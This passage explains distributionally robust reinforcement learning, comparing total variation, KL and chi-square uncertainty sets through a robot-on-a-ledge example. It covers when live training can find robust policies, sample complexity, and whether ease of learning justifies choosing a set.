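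If the robot takes the right exit, its robust value is 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 19. If it takes the wrong one, the value is 18, and if it tosses a coin to decide, the value is 18.5. Live training cannot reveal the right exit, so no learner can guarantee a loss below 0.5. A learner with a simulator could place the robot in the pit and try both exits.

Lu and coauthors (2024) avoid this difficulty by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. The worst case under total variation depends on the nominal distribution and on the lowest value of any state, so a learner that knows this value is zero can calculate the worst case from the states it visits. In the example, if a state with value zero were added, the adversary would send the robot there instead of to the pit, and the robust value would be 18 whichever exit the robot preferred.

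The ledge path satisfies this assumption because a fallen robot receives no reward. But the assumption makes learning possible only by making the unseen state irrelevant to the robust value, so the robot still does not learn how to get out of the pit.

KL and chi-square adversaries cannot send the agent to a state that the nominal model rules out, but they can make rare states much more common. Suppose the robot reaches some state only after three accidents in a row, each with nominal probability 0.01. A KL adversary with radius 0.1 can raise each probability to about 0.08. The robot would then reach the state about once in 1,900 runs, compared with once in a million in live training. Each further accident in the chain multiplies the ratio between these two frequencies by about eight.

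Later work extends live learning to larger problems. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies learners that represent values with a general function, such as a neural network, instead of a table. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) does the same for several agents, with results for chi-square and KL sets. The 2026 paper first bounds the total loss over all training runs. The expected loss of a policy picked at random from those runs is then at most the average loss per run. For example, if the total loss after k runs is at most 100√k, the average is at most 100/√k, which is 0.1 after a million runs.

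### Whether ease of learning is a reason to prefer a set

Total variation needs the fewest samples, so a designer with little data might choose it. The requirement is low because its adversary leaves the agent less to learn. With a radius of 1, the set contains every possible kernel, so the nominal model is irrelevant and the learner needs no transition data. The robust-optimal policy then takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Similarly, a KL set with a very large radius is easy to learn because the agent assumes that the worst possible outcome always happens.

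The comparison also depends on whether error is measured in absolute terms or relative to the range of values. With γ = 0.99 and a total variation radius of 0.1, the values of different states can differ by only about 10, compared with 100 in ordinary learning. An error of one per cent of the range is therefore ε = 0.1 for total variation and ε = 1 for ordinary learning. Although the bound for total variation is a tenth of the ordinary one when ε is the same, at these errors it is ten times larger, at 10⁷ samples per pair compared with 10⁶.

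Also, more data can remove only the estimation error. If a total variation set makes the robot hurry along the ledge path, although creeping would earn more, the robot would still hurry with unlimited samples from the nominal model, because hurrying is robust-optimal for that set.

Sample complexity is a better reason to choose one set over another when both describe the expected disturbance about equally well, particularly if each sample comes from a real machine. A designer with a fast simulator may be able to collect ten times as many samples, but more samples cannot correct an unsuitable set. If a KL set seems to need too much data because of a few very rare transitions, the designer can also look for better information about those transitions before switching to another set.
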